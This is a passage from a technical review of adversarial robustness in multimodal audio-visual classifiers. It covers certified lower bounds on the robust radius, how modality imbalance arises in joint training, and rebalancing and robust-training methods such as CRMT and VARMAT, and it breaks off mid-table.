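$$\|\delta\|_2 \ge \frac{c_1z_1 + c_2z_2 + \beta}{\sqrt{(c_1t_1)^2 + (c_2t_2)^2}}$$

In their version of the proof, Yang and colleagues also argue that the shortest successful perturbation must lower both margins, but Step 3 makes that argument unnecessary. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *SAGG*, give a shorter proof of a similar bound along these lines.

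For an attack on modality 1 alone, $\delta_2$ is zero and step 4 already gives the answer:

$$\|\delta_1\|_2 \ge \frac{c_1z_1 + c_2z_2 + \beta}{c_1t_1}$$

Step 4 also covers separate limits for each modality, without the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality that the shared radius requires. If the attacker may change the modalities by up to $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, the model's answer is safe from this rival as long as $\eta_1\varepsilon_1 + \eta_2\varepsilon_2 < G$. When the two limits are equal, the answer is safe from this rival for any limit below $G/(\eta_1+\eta_2)$.

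For the tap-dancing clip, the bounds are 0.50 for a shared radius, 0.63 for the sound alone, 0.83 for the frame alone and 0.36 for equal separate limits. The 0.50 matches the tie found earlier with a perturbation of 0.4 in the sound and 0.3 in the frame. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality holds with equality when the perturbation lengths are proportional to the indicators, so the strongest attacker divides a shared budget in that proportion.

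The single-modality bound also shows how much a clean second input is worth. With $\beta = 0$, it is the sum of two terms:

$$\frac{z_1}{t_1} + \frac{c_2z_2}{c_1t_1}$$

The first term is the robust radius modality 1 would have on its own, and the second is the clean modality's contribution. In the clip, the sound alone gives 0.5 and the frame adds 0.125. If the clean modality favors the rival, $z_2$ is negative and the second term reduces the radius. Li, Qu and colleagues' existence theorem depends on this case.

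Bounds for more modalities have the same form, with longer sums. Suppose a model has $k$ modalities with equal margins, weights and sensitivities, and no bias. Its bound is $k$ times that of a model with just one of them against an attack on one modality, $\sqrt{k}$ times against a shared radius, and no larger against equal separate limits. Whether adding an equally good sensor helps can therefore depend entirely on the attacker's budget.

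### How much weight a modality can bear

Raising a modality's fusion weight increases both its contribution to the lead and its vulnerability indicator, so the shared-radius bound can rise or fall. The table shows the bound as the first weight grows in an invented example with margins of 2 and 1, no bias and the second weight fixed at 1.

| Sensitivities | Weight 0 | Weight 0.22 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 10 |
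|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.12 | 2.24 | 2.09 |
| 3 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

When both modalities are equally sensitive, raising the first modality's weight from 1 to 2 raises the bound from $3/\sqrt{2} = 2.12$ to $5/\sqrt{5} = 2.24$. When the first modality is three times as sensitive as the second, the same change lowers the bound from $3/\sqrt{10} = 0.95$ to $5/\sqrt{37} = 0.82$. In that case, even equal weights give a slightly lower bound than ignoring the first modality, although the first modality separates the two classes better.

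Setting the derivative to zero gives the turning point. When both margins are positive and there is no bias, more weight on modality 1 raises the bound only while

$$\frac{c_1}{c_2} < \frac{z_1/t_1^2}{z_2/t_2^2}$$

The limit is 2 in the first row and 2/9 in the second. Favoring one modality therefore reduces robustness when that modality is too sensitive for its margin, and sensitivity counts more than margin because it is squared. Even a stable modality can get too much weight, but the loss is small. In the first row, the radius falls only from 2.24 to 2.09 when the weight rises from 2 to 10.

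At the turning point, the bound is $\sqrt{(z_1/t_1)^2 + (z_2/t_2)^2}$, which is larger than either modality gives alone. So for any one clip and one rival, some choice of weights makes fusion beneficial. But a trained model has to use the same weights for every clip, and they can't suit all of them.

The fusion weight $c_m$ alone is a poor measure of how much a model prefers a modality. Doubling an encoder's features and halving the classifier's weights on them leaves every prediction unchanged, but it halves $c_m$ and doubles $z_m$ and $t_m$. Only the products $c_mz_m$ and $c_mt_m$ stay the same, so only they describe how the model behaves. Yang and colleagues' argument that the preferred modality receives a larger $c_m$ therefore makes sense only if the scale of the features is fixed.

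The same problem affects a later version of the bound. In *Multimodal Negative Learning*, Gong, Gao and colleagues (2025) adapted it to models that take a weighted average of the logits of separate classifiers. Their margin is the lead within one modality's own logits, and they conclude that larger margins make the whole system more robust. This follows only if the sensitivities don't change. Doubling all of one modality's logits doubles both its margin and its sensitivity, which has the same effect as doubling its weight. With the numbers in the second row of the table, that lowers the bound from 0.95 to 0.82.

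### When unequal indicators matter

Yang and colleagues also argue that a model is less robust when one indicator is much larger than the other. The formula supports this for some budgets. In the next invented example, the lead is 6 and only the indicators change.

| Indicators | Shared radius | More vulnerable modality alone | Equal separate limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
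| 5 and 1 | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 4.12 and 1 | 1.41 | 1.46 | 1.17 |

The first two rows have the same total, 6. Moving from 3 and 3 to 5 and 1 lowers the shared-radius bound from 1.41 to 1.18 and the worst single-modality bound from 2 to 1.2. The bound for equal separate limits stays at 1 because it depends only on the total.

In the second row, the bound for a joint attack with a shared radius is only slightly lower than for an attack on the first modality alone (1.18 against 1.20). Yang and colleagues describe this case, in which the more vulnerable modality almost completely determines the bound.

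The effect of imbalance depends on what is held fixed. The indicators in the third row have the same sum of squares as those in the first, and in this comparison imbalance leaves the shared-radius bound unchanged and raises the bound for equal separate limits. Only the worst single-modality bound falls in both comparisons. At a given lead, it depends only on the larger indicator, so imbalance reliably lowers it.

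Using Cauchy-Schwarz where it isn't needed can make imbalance look harmful. Zhang and Zhang apply it to perturbations of equal size in every modality. For two modalities, their formula divides the lead by $\sqrt{2(\eta_1^2+\eta_2^2)}$, apart from a constant factor, while stopping at step 4 gives the lead divided by $\eta_1+\eta_2$. With a lead of 6 and indicators of 3 and 3, both versions give 1. With indicators of 5 and 1, theirs gives 0.83, although step 4 still guarantees 1.

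If the sensitivities measure change per unit of L-infinity perturbation, the bound for an L-infinity budget is $G/(\eta_1+\eta_2)$, whether the budget is shared or separate. The derivation doesn't use Cauchy-Schwarz here either.

The indicators also inherit the problem of units, so a ratio of 5 to 1 between sound and image means little by itself.

### Every rival class counts

The derivation above covers a single rival. Yang and colleagues' theorem uses the "closest label", which their appendix calls the runner-up. But the class with the second-highest logit is not always the easiest for an attacker to reach, because fusion weights and sensitivities differ between rivals.

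Suppose chopping wood trails tap dancing by 2.5, with indicators of 4 and 3, while ripping paper trails by 3.0, with indicators of 8 and 6. The bound is 0.5 for chopping wood, the runner-up, but only 0.3 for ripping paper. A guarantee has to use the smallest bound over all rivals:

$$P(x) \ge \min_{j\ne y}\ \frac{c_{1j}z_{1j} + c_{2j}z_{2j} + \beta_j}{\sqrt{(c_{1j}t_{1j})^2 + (c_{2j}t_{2j})^2}}$$

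Yang and colleagues' Kinetics-Sounds models have 31 classes, so this requires 30 bounds per clip and, in each modality, a sensitivity for each of the 465 pairs of classes.

Zhang and Zhang avoid the extra work by using one constant per modality for all classes. Each constant is the encoder's Lipschitz constant multiplied by the most that the classifier's weights on that modality can stretch a feature vector. Since the constants are the same for every rival class, checking the runner-up is enough. However, the guaranteed radius is smaller because the constants have to allow for the worst pair of classes.

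Their bound also divides by 2, to allow for the true class's score falling and the rival's rising, both at the maximum rate. The general certificate in *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) divides by $\sqrt{2}$ instead. The Lipschitz constant limits the length of the whole vector of score changes, so the two scores can't both change at the maximum rate at once. For the same model, that certificate would be 41% larger.

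### Finding the sensitivities

The bound is useful as a guarantee only if someone can compute the sensitivities or prove an upper limit on them. Yang and colleagues call the calculation "computationally demanding". *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) collects results on how hard it is. Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer network with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero. NP-hard means that an efficient method that worked for every network would also give efficient solutions to a large family of problems that have no known efficient method. For three-layer networks, even approximating the constant within a fixed factor is NP-hard.

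These results concern the worst possible networks, and we can still compute a safe overestimate. The simplest method multiplies the constants of the individual layers, but Brau and colleagues warn that the result is usually far too pessimistic. In a plain 18-layer network, a constant of 2 per layer gives an overestimate of 262,144. The true constant is usually much smaller, because the direction one layer stretches most is seldom the one the next layer stretches most.

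Better overestimates of sensitivity exist for some networks. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) computes one for plain feedforward networks, using an amount of computation that grows only in proportion to the number of layers. The method considers only inputs within a chosen distance of a given example, which makes the overestimate tighter. This local overestimate is enough for the bound here, provided that the guarantee covers only inputs within that distance.

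Another solution is to build a network whose constant is known in advance. Brau and colleagues describe layers that cannot enlarge any change to their input, so a network made only of these layers can't either. In a multimodal model with two such encoders, every $t_m$ would be at most 1. The denominator of the bound would then depend only on the classifier's weights, and checking all 30 rivals would be easy. But Brau and colleagues note that unless the encoders are also trained to produce large margins, the certificates are correct but close to zero.

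Measuring how much a network stretches sampled inputs is easier, but it doesn't give a guarantee. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes a training penalty meant to keep the Lipschitz constant at or below a chosen value. In one run on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the chosen value was 0.032 and the average measured stretch was 0.049. The true constant is the maximum stretch, so it must be at least 0.049. The paper therefore treats its robustness results as empirical and does not present the calculated radius as certified.

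Zhang and Zhang use "certified" more loosely. For an ordinary audio-visual model on Kinetics-Sounds, they report Lipschitz constants of 8.74 for the sound encoder and 6.31 for the image encoder, an average lead of 1.82 and a mean "certified radius" of 0.073. They estimated the constants from the encoders' Jacobians, which are tables of how each feature responds to tiny changes in each input value. A Jacobian describes the network only near one input, and the network may be more sensitive elsewhere. If so, the estimated constants could be too low, which would make the radius too large. The reported radius therefore approximates the bound but doesn't prove that smaller perturbations are harmless.

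### A low bound and a successful attack

Even with exact sensitivities, the formula bounds the true radius on one side only. *LiST* (2026) explains that, similarly, certified accuracy at a given budget is at most the true robust accuracy, which is at most the accuracy under any actual attack. The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be large.

This weakens Yang and colleagues' explanation of why attacks on one modality work better. They show that the modality with the larger indicator has the smaller lower bound, and conclude that attacks on it are more effective. But if the bounds were 1.2 for sound and 2.0 for the frame, and the true radii were 5.0 and 2.1, both bounds would be valid and the frame would still be the better target.

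The true radius equals the bound only if every step of the proof is tight. Most of the gap probably comes from step 4, which assumes that the margin falls at its maximum rate all the way from the clip to the boundary. That maximum may occur only at inputs quite unlike the clip, or in a direction the attacker has no reason to take.

Some evidence suggests that the indicators are informative anyway. Yang and colleagues estimated them for each pair of classes in their ordinary Kinetics-Sounds model and found that sound was the more vulnerable modality, as their attacks had also shown. This agreement supports the indicators' ranking of the two modalities, but it doesn't show that the formula predicts how much damage an attack will do.

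Differences in encoder sensitivity alone may not explain why the sound attack did about 20 times as much damage as the frame attack on Yang and colleagues' ordinary model. Zhang and Zhang, whose model also used ResNet-18 encoders and had the same clean accuracy, estimated that their sound encoder was only 1.4 times as sensitive as their image encoder. With equal fusion weights and similar features, the bound against an attack on the image would be about 1.4 times the bound against an attack on the sound. Unequal fusion weights could explain part of the difference, as could a steep drop in accuracy once the attack exceeds the typical radius.

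Even networks built to have a known constant show this gap. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) compares certificates with the strongest of three attacks on networks that label every pixel of a pet photograph. The gap seemed to widen as the perturbation budget grew. One reason the paper gives is that the certificate has to allow for output changes that become harder to achieve. Another is that the attacks may have missed the worst perturbation, so part of the gap may come from weak attacks rather than a loose bound.

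### Models that mix modalities early

The proof requires each margin to depend on only one modality, so that a change to the sound cannot affect $z_2$, the margin of the frame. This requirement fails in a transformer whose layers exchange information between sound and image patches, because the sound can then affect both margins. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such models are "beyond our assumption".

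Their appendix offers a repair. Each margin gets two sensitivities, one for each input, with $t_{mn}$ as the sensitivity of margin $m$ to input $n$. The indicator for an attack on input 1 becomes

$$\eta_1 = c_1t_{11} + c_2t_{21}$$

and the rest of the proof goes through as before. Suppose the lead is 3 and both fusion weights are 1. If the sound affects only its own margin, with a sensitivity of 1, the bound against an attack on the sound is 3. If it also affects the frame's margin, with a sensitivity of 2, the bound drops to 1. The clean frame still contributes to the lead, but the attacker can now reduce that contribution through the sound.

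The repair requires finite sensitivities. Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention layers have no overall Lipschitz constant, because their weights depend on the inputs and a small change can alter the output more when the inputs are larger. Pixels and sound samples have a limited range, which keeps a whole model's sensitivities finite in practice, but the proven bounds may be too large to give a useful radius. Researchers have designed attention layers with a known constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, which include the ResNet encoders.

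## How training on uneven modalities creates a weak point

When an attacker alters one modality, the clean modality protects the model only if its encoder has learned to tell the classes apart. When two encoders train together on one shared loss, one of them often learns much less than it would have alone. That weaker encoder gives the model little protection when an attacker alters the other encoder's input.

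### How one encoder falls behind

Take a clip with one rival class, and split the lead $G$ into a contribution $G_a$ from the sound and $G_v$ from the frame. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, is then $\log(1+e^{-G})$. If $\theta_v$ stands for the weights of the frame's encoder, their gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_v} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{G}}\;\frac{\partial G_v}{\partial \theta_v}$$

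The first fraction is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong class. It depends only on the total lead, whichever input produced it, so one encoder's progress can hold back the other:

1. At the start the lead is zero, the fraction is 0.5, and both encoders get large gradients.
2. If the sound is easier to learn, its contribution grows faster and brings the shared loss down.
3. The fraction shrinks for both encoders, even though the frame's encoder has learned little.
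4. The frame's margin stays small, because the remaining gradients hardly change its encoder.

If the sound contributes 4.0 to the lead and the frame contributes 0.5, the fraction is 0.011. In a frame-only network with a lead of 0.5, it would be 0.38, or 34 times as large.

A simple invented model shows the effect over a whole training run. Each contribution starts at zero and grows at a rate equal to the fraction times a learning speed, which is 4 for the sound and 1 for the frame. After 20 units of time, the contributions are:

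| | Sound | Frame | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained together | 3.66 | 0.91 | 4.57 |
| Trained separately, then added | 4.34 | 2.90 | 7.24 |

With joint training, the frame's lead is less than a third of what it could have been. Training jointly for ten times as long raises the frame's contribution only to 1.38.

Two papers that used a 34-class version of Kinetics-Sounds suggest that real losses can be large too. Xu, Kou and colleagues (2025), in *Contribution-Guided Asymmetric Learning for Robust Multimodal Fusion under Imbalance and Noise*, trained one network per modality and got 48.7% accuracy from sound and 52.4% from frames. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forced Modality Balance*, report each input's accuracy after joint training, which was 52.0% for sound but only 35.5% for frames. The two groups' joint models had similar accuracy with both inputs (65.0% and 64.6%),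 which makes the comparison more credible, though differences between the set-ups could still explain part of the gap.

### Three accounts of the cause

Later papers usually cite three earlier ones, which give different explanations for why this happens. Wang, Tran and Feiszli's *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?* (2020) attributes it to modalities overfitting and generalizing at different rates, so no single training schedule suits both. Wu, Jastrzebski and colleagues (2022) describe learning as "greedy", meaning that the model relies more on the modality that is easier to learn and may overlook the others. Huang, Lin and colleagues' *Modality Competition* (2022) is a theoretical analysis that later papers summarize in two ways. Yang and colleagues cite it for the idea that a model with one reliable modality is slow to learn from the rest, while Kenneth, Khosmood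 and Edalat's *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* (2026) cites it for conflicting gradients.

The effect of longer training would depend on the cause. If the slower encoder just gets small gradients, more training helps it a little, as in the invented model. If the faster encoder is already overfitting, more training makes the model worse. If the gradients conflict, the encoders hinder each other even when both gradients are large.

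The modality that is easier to learn is not necessarily the more informative one. In the Kinetics-Sounds comparison above, the frames fell behind although they were the slightly better predictor. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (Burenko and Vetrov, 2026) constructs an extreme case from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. It splits the set into two parts and treats each as a modality, so each example pairs two different photographs from the same class. With 95% of the photographs in one modality and 5% in the other, a joint network classified 34.0% of test examples correctly, compared with 78.5% for a pair of networks trained only on the larger modality.

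The joint network trains on every photograph in the smaller part about 19 times in each pass through the data. It can presumably memorize these photographs early, which lowers the training loss without helping on new photographs and leaves the encoder for the better modality little to learn from. Burenko and Vetrov say that the slower modality is typically the stronger one. Xiong and colleagues describe the opposite, where a stronger and faster modality overshadows a weaker one. Both cases fit the gradient formula, which depends only on speed.

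Fusion can also make the stronger modality less accurate. Kenneth and colleagues trained a model to recognize styles of humor from text, sound and video, using attention layers that let each modality draw on the others. Accuracy from the text pathway fell from 74.9% before fusion to 56.4% after it. They attribute the drop to the architecture, which mixes noisier signals into the text features. However, the text skips part of the network it was trained with in their test, which may account for some of the drop.

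### Three ways to rebalance training

Wang, Tran and Feiszli's Gradient Blending gives each modality its own classification loss and weights the losses according to how much each branch overfits relative to how much it generalizes. The frame's own loss stays high until the frame alone can identify the event, so its encoder keeps getting useful gradients. In the invented model, adding such a loss at full weight would raise the frame's contribution to at least 2.90.

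On-the-fly gradient modulation (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2022) keeps the shared loss but changes the size of the updates. It repeatedly compares how much each modality contributes and shrinks the gradients of the one that contributes more. In the invented model, slowing the sound's learning to the frame's speed doubles the frame's contribution to 1.81 but lowers the total lead from 4.57 to 3.62. Training would have to run longer to recover the lost lead.

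Prototypical rebalancing (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) evaluates each modality separately by comparing an example's features with prototypes, which are typical feature vectors for each class. It uses the results to speed up learning in the slower modality and limit the influence of the dominant one.

### Rebalanced models under attack

Yang and colleagues tested all three methods with a PGD attack on both inputs, using a shared L2 radius of 0.5. One of their datasets, UCF101, covers 101 kinds of human action. Its two modalities are a color frame and optical flow, which records the motion between frames. The table gives accuracy in percent.

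| Training | Kinetics-Sounds, clean | Attacked | UCF101, clean | Attacked | VGGSound, clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3 | 26.8 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 49.6 | 5.6 |
| Gradient Blending | 70.4 | 34.4 | 78.4 | 20.5 | 52.9 | 17.4 |
| Gradient modulation | 65.1 | 27.0 | 74.3 | 37.7 | 49.8 | 6.9 |
| Prototypical rebalancing | 68.9 | 33.1 | 74.2 | 29.2 | 50.3 | 5.9 |

Gradient Blending triples accuracy under attack on VGGSound but halves it on UCF101, where it also has better clean accuracy than ordinary training and the other two methods. All three methods lower robustness on UCF101. Testing only with the one-step FGM attack would have missed most of the harm from Gradient Blending, which scores 7 points below ordinary training under FGM but 23 points below it under PGD.

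Yang and colleagues don't explain the UCF101 result. A model that learns to use its second input may also give the attacker a second input worth changing. Or the rebalanced encoders may have gained larger margins but also become more sensitive, which would cancel the benefit. The damage isn't specific to rebalancing. On the same test, Tian and Xu's defense scored 24.3%, and mixup, which trains on blends of examples, scored 19.2%.

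Higher clean accuracy also came with less robustness in a separate UCF101 test, which added the difference between frames as a third input. When Yang and colleagues started their own method from encoders pretrained on photographs, its clean accuracy rose from 56.4% to 85.1%, but its accuracy under PGD fell from 43.1% to 26.2%.

A rebalancing method can also fail to make a model use its modalities more evenly. The next table shows how well seven Kinetics-Sounds models performed without sound, their preferred input, and when PGD altered both inputs. It includes two methods not yet described. The multi-task method also trains the model on each modality by itself, and the unimodal ensemble combines single-modality models and adapts them to missing inputs.

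| Training | Sound missing | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient modulation | 20.7% | 27.0% |
| Ordinary | 23.0% | 26.8% |
| Multi-task | 29.9% | 34.5% |
| Prototypical rebalancing | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| Gradient Blending | 43.0% | 34.4% |
| Unimodal ensemble | 46.7% | 31.3% |
| CRMT | 59.1% | 46.8% |

The model trained with gradient modulation used the frames slightly less well than the ordinarily trained model, so its result is weak evidence about whether balancing the modalities improves robustness. Models that use the frames better tend to be more robust, but not consistently. The unimodal ensemble scores 17 points higher than the multi-task method when the sound is removed, but 3 points lower under attack.

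### Training on the bound

Yang and colleagues designed their own method, Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training (CRMT), to raise the lower bound on the robust radius. In an ordinary classifier, the same weights set both the margins and the influence of each modality, so a change meant to improve one can harm the other. CRMT separates them by writing the logit of class $k$ as

$$h_k = a_k^{(1)}\,s_k^{(1)} + a_k^{(2)}\,s_k^{(2)} + b_k, \qquad s_k^{(m)} = u_k^{(m)}\cdot f_m(x_m)$$

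Within each modality $m$, the class vectors $u_k^{(m)}$ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. They determine the score $s_k^{(m)}$ that the modality gives to class $k$, and a separate weight $a_k^{(m)}$ determines how much that score counts.

Training then has two steps. The first minimizes the usual loss plus a multiple of a margin term, averaged over the training examples:

$$L_1 = \log \sum_{m=1}^{2}\sum_{k\neq y} e^{\,s_k^{(m)}-s_y^{(m)}}$$

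The modality that separates the true class $y$ from its rivals least well contributes most to the sum. If there is one rival, and $y$ leads it by 4.0 in the sound's scores and 0.5 in the frame's, the frame accounts for 97% of the sum and gets 97% of the term's gradient. Because of the logarithm, the term's gradients with respect to the leads add up to the same total however large the leads become, so the frame's encoder keeps learning after the sound has made the usual loss small.

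A network can lower this term without becoming more robust by making all its features larger, which raises the sensitivity as much as the margin. The second step partly compensates by freezing the encoders and class vectors and adjusting only the weights $a_k^{(m)}$ to raise the average bound, which takes sensitivity into account. This can reduce the influence of an unstable encoder but can't make the encoder stable.

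Yang and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately on UCF101. Each training step improved robustness, especially against larger perturbations, but the right-angled class vectors alone didn't. One round of the two steps gave most of the benefit.

The attack used to test extra rounds may have been weak. After four rounds, accuracy under one-step attacks fell to 41.1% at a radius of 0.7, but only to 36.3% at a radius of 3.0. The attack probably overshoots at the larger radius, since making the radius over four times as large lowered accuracy by only 4.8 percentage points.

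#### Compared with adversarial training

The main results look different when compared with adversarial training, which Yang and colleagues ran with attacks on both inputs. The PGD attack is the same as before, and the scores are again percentages.

| Training | Kinetics-Sounds, clean | Attacked | UCF101, clean | Attacked | VGGSound, clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRMT | 75.8 | 46.8 | 78.9 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 12.4 |
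| Adversarial | 65.6 | 50.7 | 72.8 | 59.8 | 50.9 | 40.9 |
| Both | 76.2 | 60.2 | 75.9 | 60.2 | 53.8 | 41.4 |

On Kinetics-Sounds, CRMT comes within 4 points of adversarial training's accuracy under attack without using any attacks during training, and it is 10 points more accurate on clean clips. It helps much less on the other two datasets. On UCF101, its accuracy under attack is almost the same as after ordinary training (43.1%), and on VGGSound it is lower than Gradient Blending's (17.4%).

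Adding CRMT to adversarial training raises accuracy under attack by 9.5 points on Kinetics-Sounds, but by only 0.4 on UCF101 and 0.5 on VGGSound. Most of the gain seems to come from better clean accuracy, because CRMT hardly changes the share of clean accuracy that a model keeps under attack. That share goes from 77% to 79% on Kinetics-Sounds, from 82% to 79% on UCF101 and from 80% to 77% on VGGSound.

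CRMT might only make the loss harder to attack, since very large scores can leave PGD with uninformative gradients. Results from an attack that shifts the joint features instead of the prediction are some evidence against this. On Kinetics-Sounds, accuracy under that attack was 34.0% with ordinary training, 55.6% with CRMT, 58.8% with adversarial training, and 68.9% with CRMT and adversarial training combined.

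The word "certifiable" in the method's name refers to the bound it trains on, not to these scores.

CRMT also can't create information that a modality lacks. In the dish-naming model, which relies almost entirely on text, CRMT raised accuracy only from 5.0% to 7.6% when the text was removed, and only from 72.8% to 73.1% under a PGD attack on the photograph.

#### When the encoders exchange information

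CRMT's gains are mostly smaller when the modalities interact earlier. Earlier interaction also breaks an assumption of CRMT's bound, so Yang and colleagues applied only the method's first step to the transformer they trained from scratch on VGGSound. Its accuracy rose from 32.6% to 34.0% under the joint PGD attack and from 22.8% to 23.7% under an attack on the sound, but fell from 43.1% to 42.8% under an attack on the frames. A convolutional model whose encoders exchange information midway had a similarly small gain on Kinetics-Sounds, from 32.1% to 33.6%.

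A pretrained transformer on Kinetics-Sounds gained much more accuracy under attack, rising from 8.7% to 20.8%. Both scores are below the 26.8% that the ordinary ResNet model reached on that dataset under the same kind of attack, even though the ResNet had lower clean accuracy. The two transformer experiments differ in both dataset and pretraining, so they don't show which difference made the larger gain possible.

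### Later methods and the tests behind them

Work from 2025 and 2026 has moved away from making modalities equal, but it offers little new evidence about adversarial attacks. Gong and colleagues tested their method with random noise, as did Xu and colleagues. In their main comparisons, Xiong and colleagues, Burenko and Vetrov, and Kenneth and colleagues measured accuracy on unaltered inputs.

Accuracy under random noise is a poor measure of robustness to attacks. When Yang and colleagues added Gaussian noise to Kinetics-Sounds clips, Gradient Blending reached 46.2% accuracy and ordinary training 52.5%, although Gradient Blending is more robust under PGD. Adversarial training nearly doubles accuracy under PGD, but it reached 52.4% with Gaussian noise, no better than ordinary training.

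#### Learning what an example is not

In Multimodal Negative Learning, Gong and colleagues let the more reliable modality teach the weaker one which wrong answers to rule out. They worry that a weak modality trained to copy a strong one would lose the information that only it has. For each example, one modality guides the other if it gives the true class a higher probability and also has a larger lead over the runner-up. If the two criteria disagree, neither modality guides the other. With $p$ for the guide's probabilities and $q$ for the weaker modality's, the extra loss is

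$$-\sum_{k\neq y} p_k \log q_k$$

This moves the weaker modality's probabilities for the wrong classes towards the guide's pattern. As written, the term would also lower the true class's probability, so the method depends on its ordinary classification losses to prevent that.

On MVSA, a set of social media posts that pair an image with text, a plain late-fusion model reached 63.5% accuracy under moderate noise. Negative learning raised this to 74.0%. But a version in which the guide also taught the true class reached 72.2%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on leaving that class out. The gains were smaller for models that already adjusted their fusion weights for each example, because these models tend to give the weaker modality little weight even after it improves.

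Gong and colleagues derive a robustness bound but test only with noisy images, noisy sound and blanked-out text. They leave adversarial settings to future work.

#### Against forcing equal contributions

Xiong and colleagues argue that some modalities carry less information about the label than others. Pushing such a modality to contribute as much as the others can make it fit noise. Their method, IIBalance, gives each modality an "information budget" based on the average confidence of a classifier trained on that modality alone. During joint training, IIBalance pulls weaker modalities towards the class prototypes of the modality with the largest budget, and the pull is stronger for modalities with smaller budgets. When the model makes a prediction, it weights each modality by its budget and by its confidence on that example.

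Confidence on the training data may be a poor measure of information, since an overfitted network can be confident about examples it has memorized. The results also give only limited support to the argument against making modalities equal. On Kinetics-Sounds, IIBalance reached 76.0%, against 75.9% for the best earlier balancing method, and on the emotion dataset CREMA-D it scored slightly lower, at 86.5% against 87.1%. It also left the two Kinetics-Sounds modalities nearly equal, with 61.3% accuracy from sound alone and 60.2% from frames alone.

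Xu and colleagues make a more direct comparison on AVE, the dataset with 28 types of event. Accuracy was 74.2% when they strengthened the gradients of the higher-contribution modality, 72.5% when they suppressed the stronger modality, 72.2% when they left the gradients alone, and 71.0% when they strengthened the gradients of the lower-contribution modality. Their measure of contribution includes how much a modality can still improve, so the modality that gets the larger updates isn't always the more accurate one. The differences are small for a dataset of 4,143 clips, and the paper's "attack strategies" are two kinds of random noise.

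### Varying one modality by degrees

One could test directly whether unevenness causes vulnerability by gradually degrading one modality and attacking the model at each stage. Burenko and Vetrov varied one modality but did not attack the model. They gave one CIFAR-100 modality 50% of the photographs and raised the other's share from 5% to 50%. The joint network did slightly better than a single network trained on the stronger modality when the two modalities were nearly balanced, and no better otherwise.

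Separately trained networks can't interfere with each other's learning in this way. Burenko and Vetrov averaged the logits of such networks, and these ensembles beat the joint network at every level of imbalance. With equal modalities, an ensemble of one network per modality scored 86.9%, compared with 82.5% for the joint network. With a 95%-to-5% split, ensembles of two networks scored higher without the weaker modality, but ensembles of four or more scored higher with it. On a two-way sentiment task with text, sound and video, however, one network per modality scored 77.2%, while an ensemble of joint networks scored 80.0%.

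Training the encoders separately doesn't make a model robust. In Yang, Lin and colleagues' kitchen-video experiment, averaging three separately trained models gave no protection against an attack on one input. Those models never shared a gradient, so competition between modalities during training can't explain their vulnerability. The most likely cause is that the encoders are unstable under small perturbations.

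Neither Burenko and Vetrov's graded experiment nor Yang and colleagues' attacks show how adversarial accuracy changes as one modality gets worse, because the experiment measures accuracy without attacks and the attacks don't vary a modality's quality. The CIFAR-100 design would suit that test well, because both modalities are photographs of the same size and type, so an equal perturbation limit would mean the same thing for each. Running the attacks on both joint and separately trained networks would also help identify the cause of the weak point. If joint training creates it, the joint networks should lose more accuracy under attack as the imbalance grows, and the separately trained ones should lose less than the joint ones. If unstable encoders are the cause, both kinds of network should be easy to fool even when the modalities are equal.

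## Scoring each modality's vulnerability by gradients and training against it

If unstable encoders cause the weak point, a defense could identify the unstable modality during training and concentrate on it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took this approach in Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training (VARMAT), which scores each modality's vulnerability from the model's gradients, then adds a training penalty that is strongest where the gradients are large.

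### A score from one gradient

The score treats the loss as linear near an example, as FGSM does. If $x_m$ stands for the features of modality $m$ and $\delta_m$ for their perturbation, then

$$\mathcal{L}(x+\delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + \sum_m \langle \nabla_{x_m}\mathcal{L},\, \delta_m\rangle$$

The budget is relative to the size of the features, so $\|\delta_m\|_F \le \lambda_m\|x_m\|_F$. Each term in the sum is largest when the perturbation points along the gradient, and it then equals the length of the gradient times the length of the perturbation. The most the loss can rise is therefore about

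$$\sum_m \lambda_m s_m, \qquad s_m = \|x_m\|_F\,\|\nabla_{x_m}\mathcal{L}\|_F$$

A modality has a high score $s_m$ if the loss responds strongly to its features or if those features are large. Feature size matters because the attacker's limit is relative, so the attacker can change large features more. One backward pass gives the scores of all modalities. The score describes the model only near one example, whereas the indicator from the margin bound needs a sensitivity that holds for every input, which makes it much harder to compute.

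### Moving the budget to the weakest modality

An attacker could also use the scores to build a stronger attack. Suppose the attacker has a total budget of $\sum_m \lambda_m = 0.6$ to divide among the modalities, and a made-up opinion clip has scores of 3 for video, 2 for text and 1 for audio. Moving 0.01 of the budget from text to video raises the predicted loss by 0.01, however much the video already has. Under this linear formula, the predicted loss is therefore highest when the whole budget goes to video. With a shared L2 radius, the best attack would instead split the budget, as in the tap-dancing clip.

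The formula is least reliable for large perturbations, and real losses often stop rising steadily long before the budget runs out. Zhang and colleagues therefore spread the budget with a temperature $T$, which they set to 0.5. In the usual softmax rule, modality $m$ gets a share proportional to $e^{s_m/T}$, so a low temperature concentrates the budget and a high one evens it out. For the invented clip, this gives:

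| Division of the budget | Video | Text | Audio | Predicted rise in loss |
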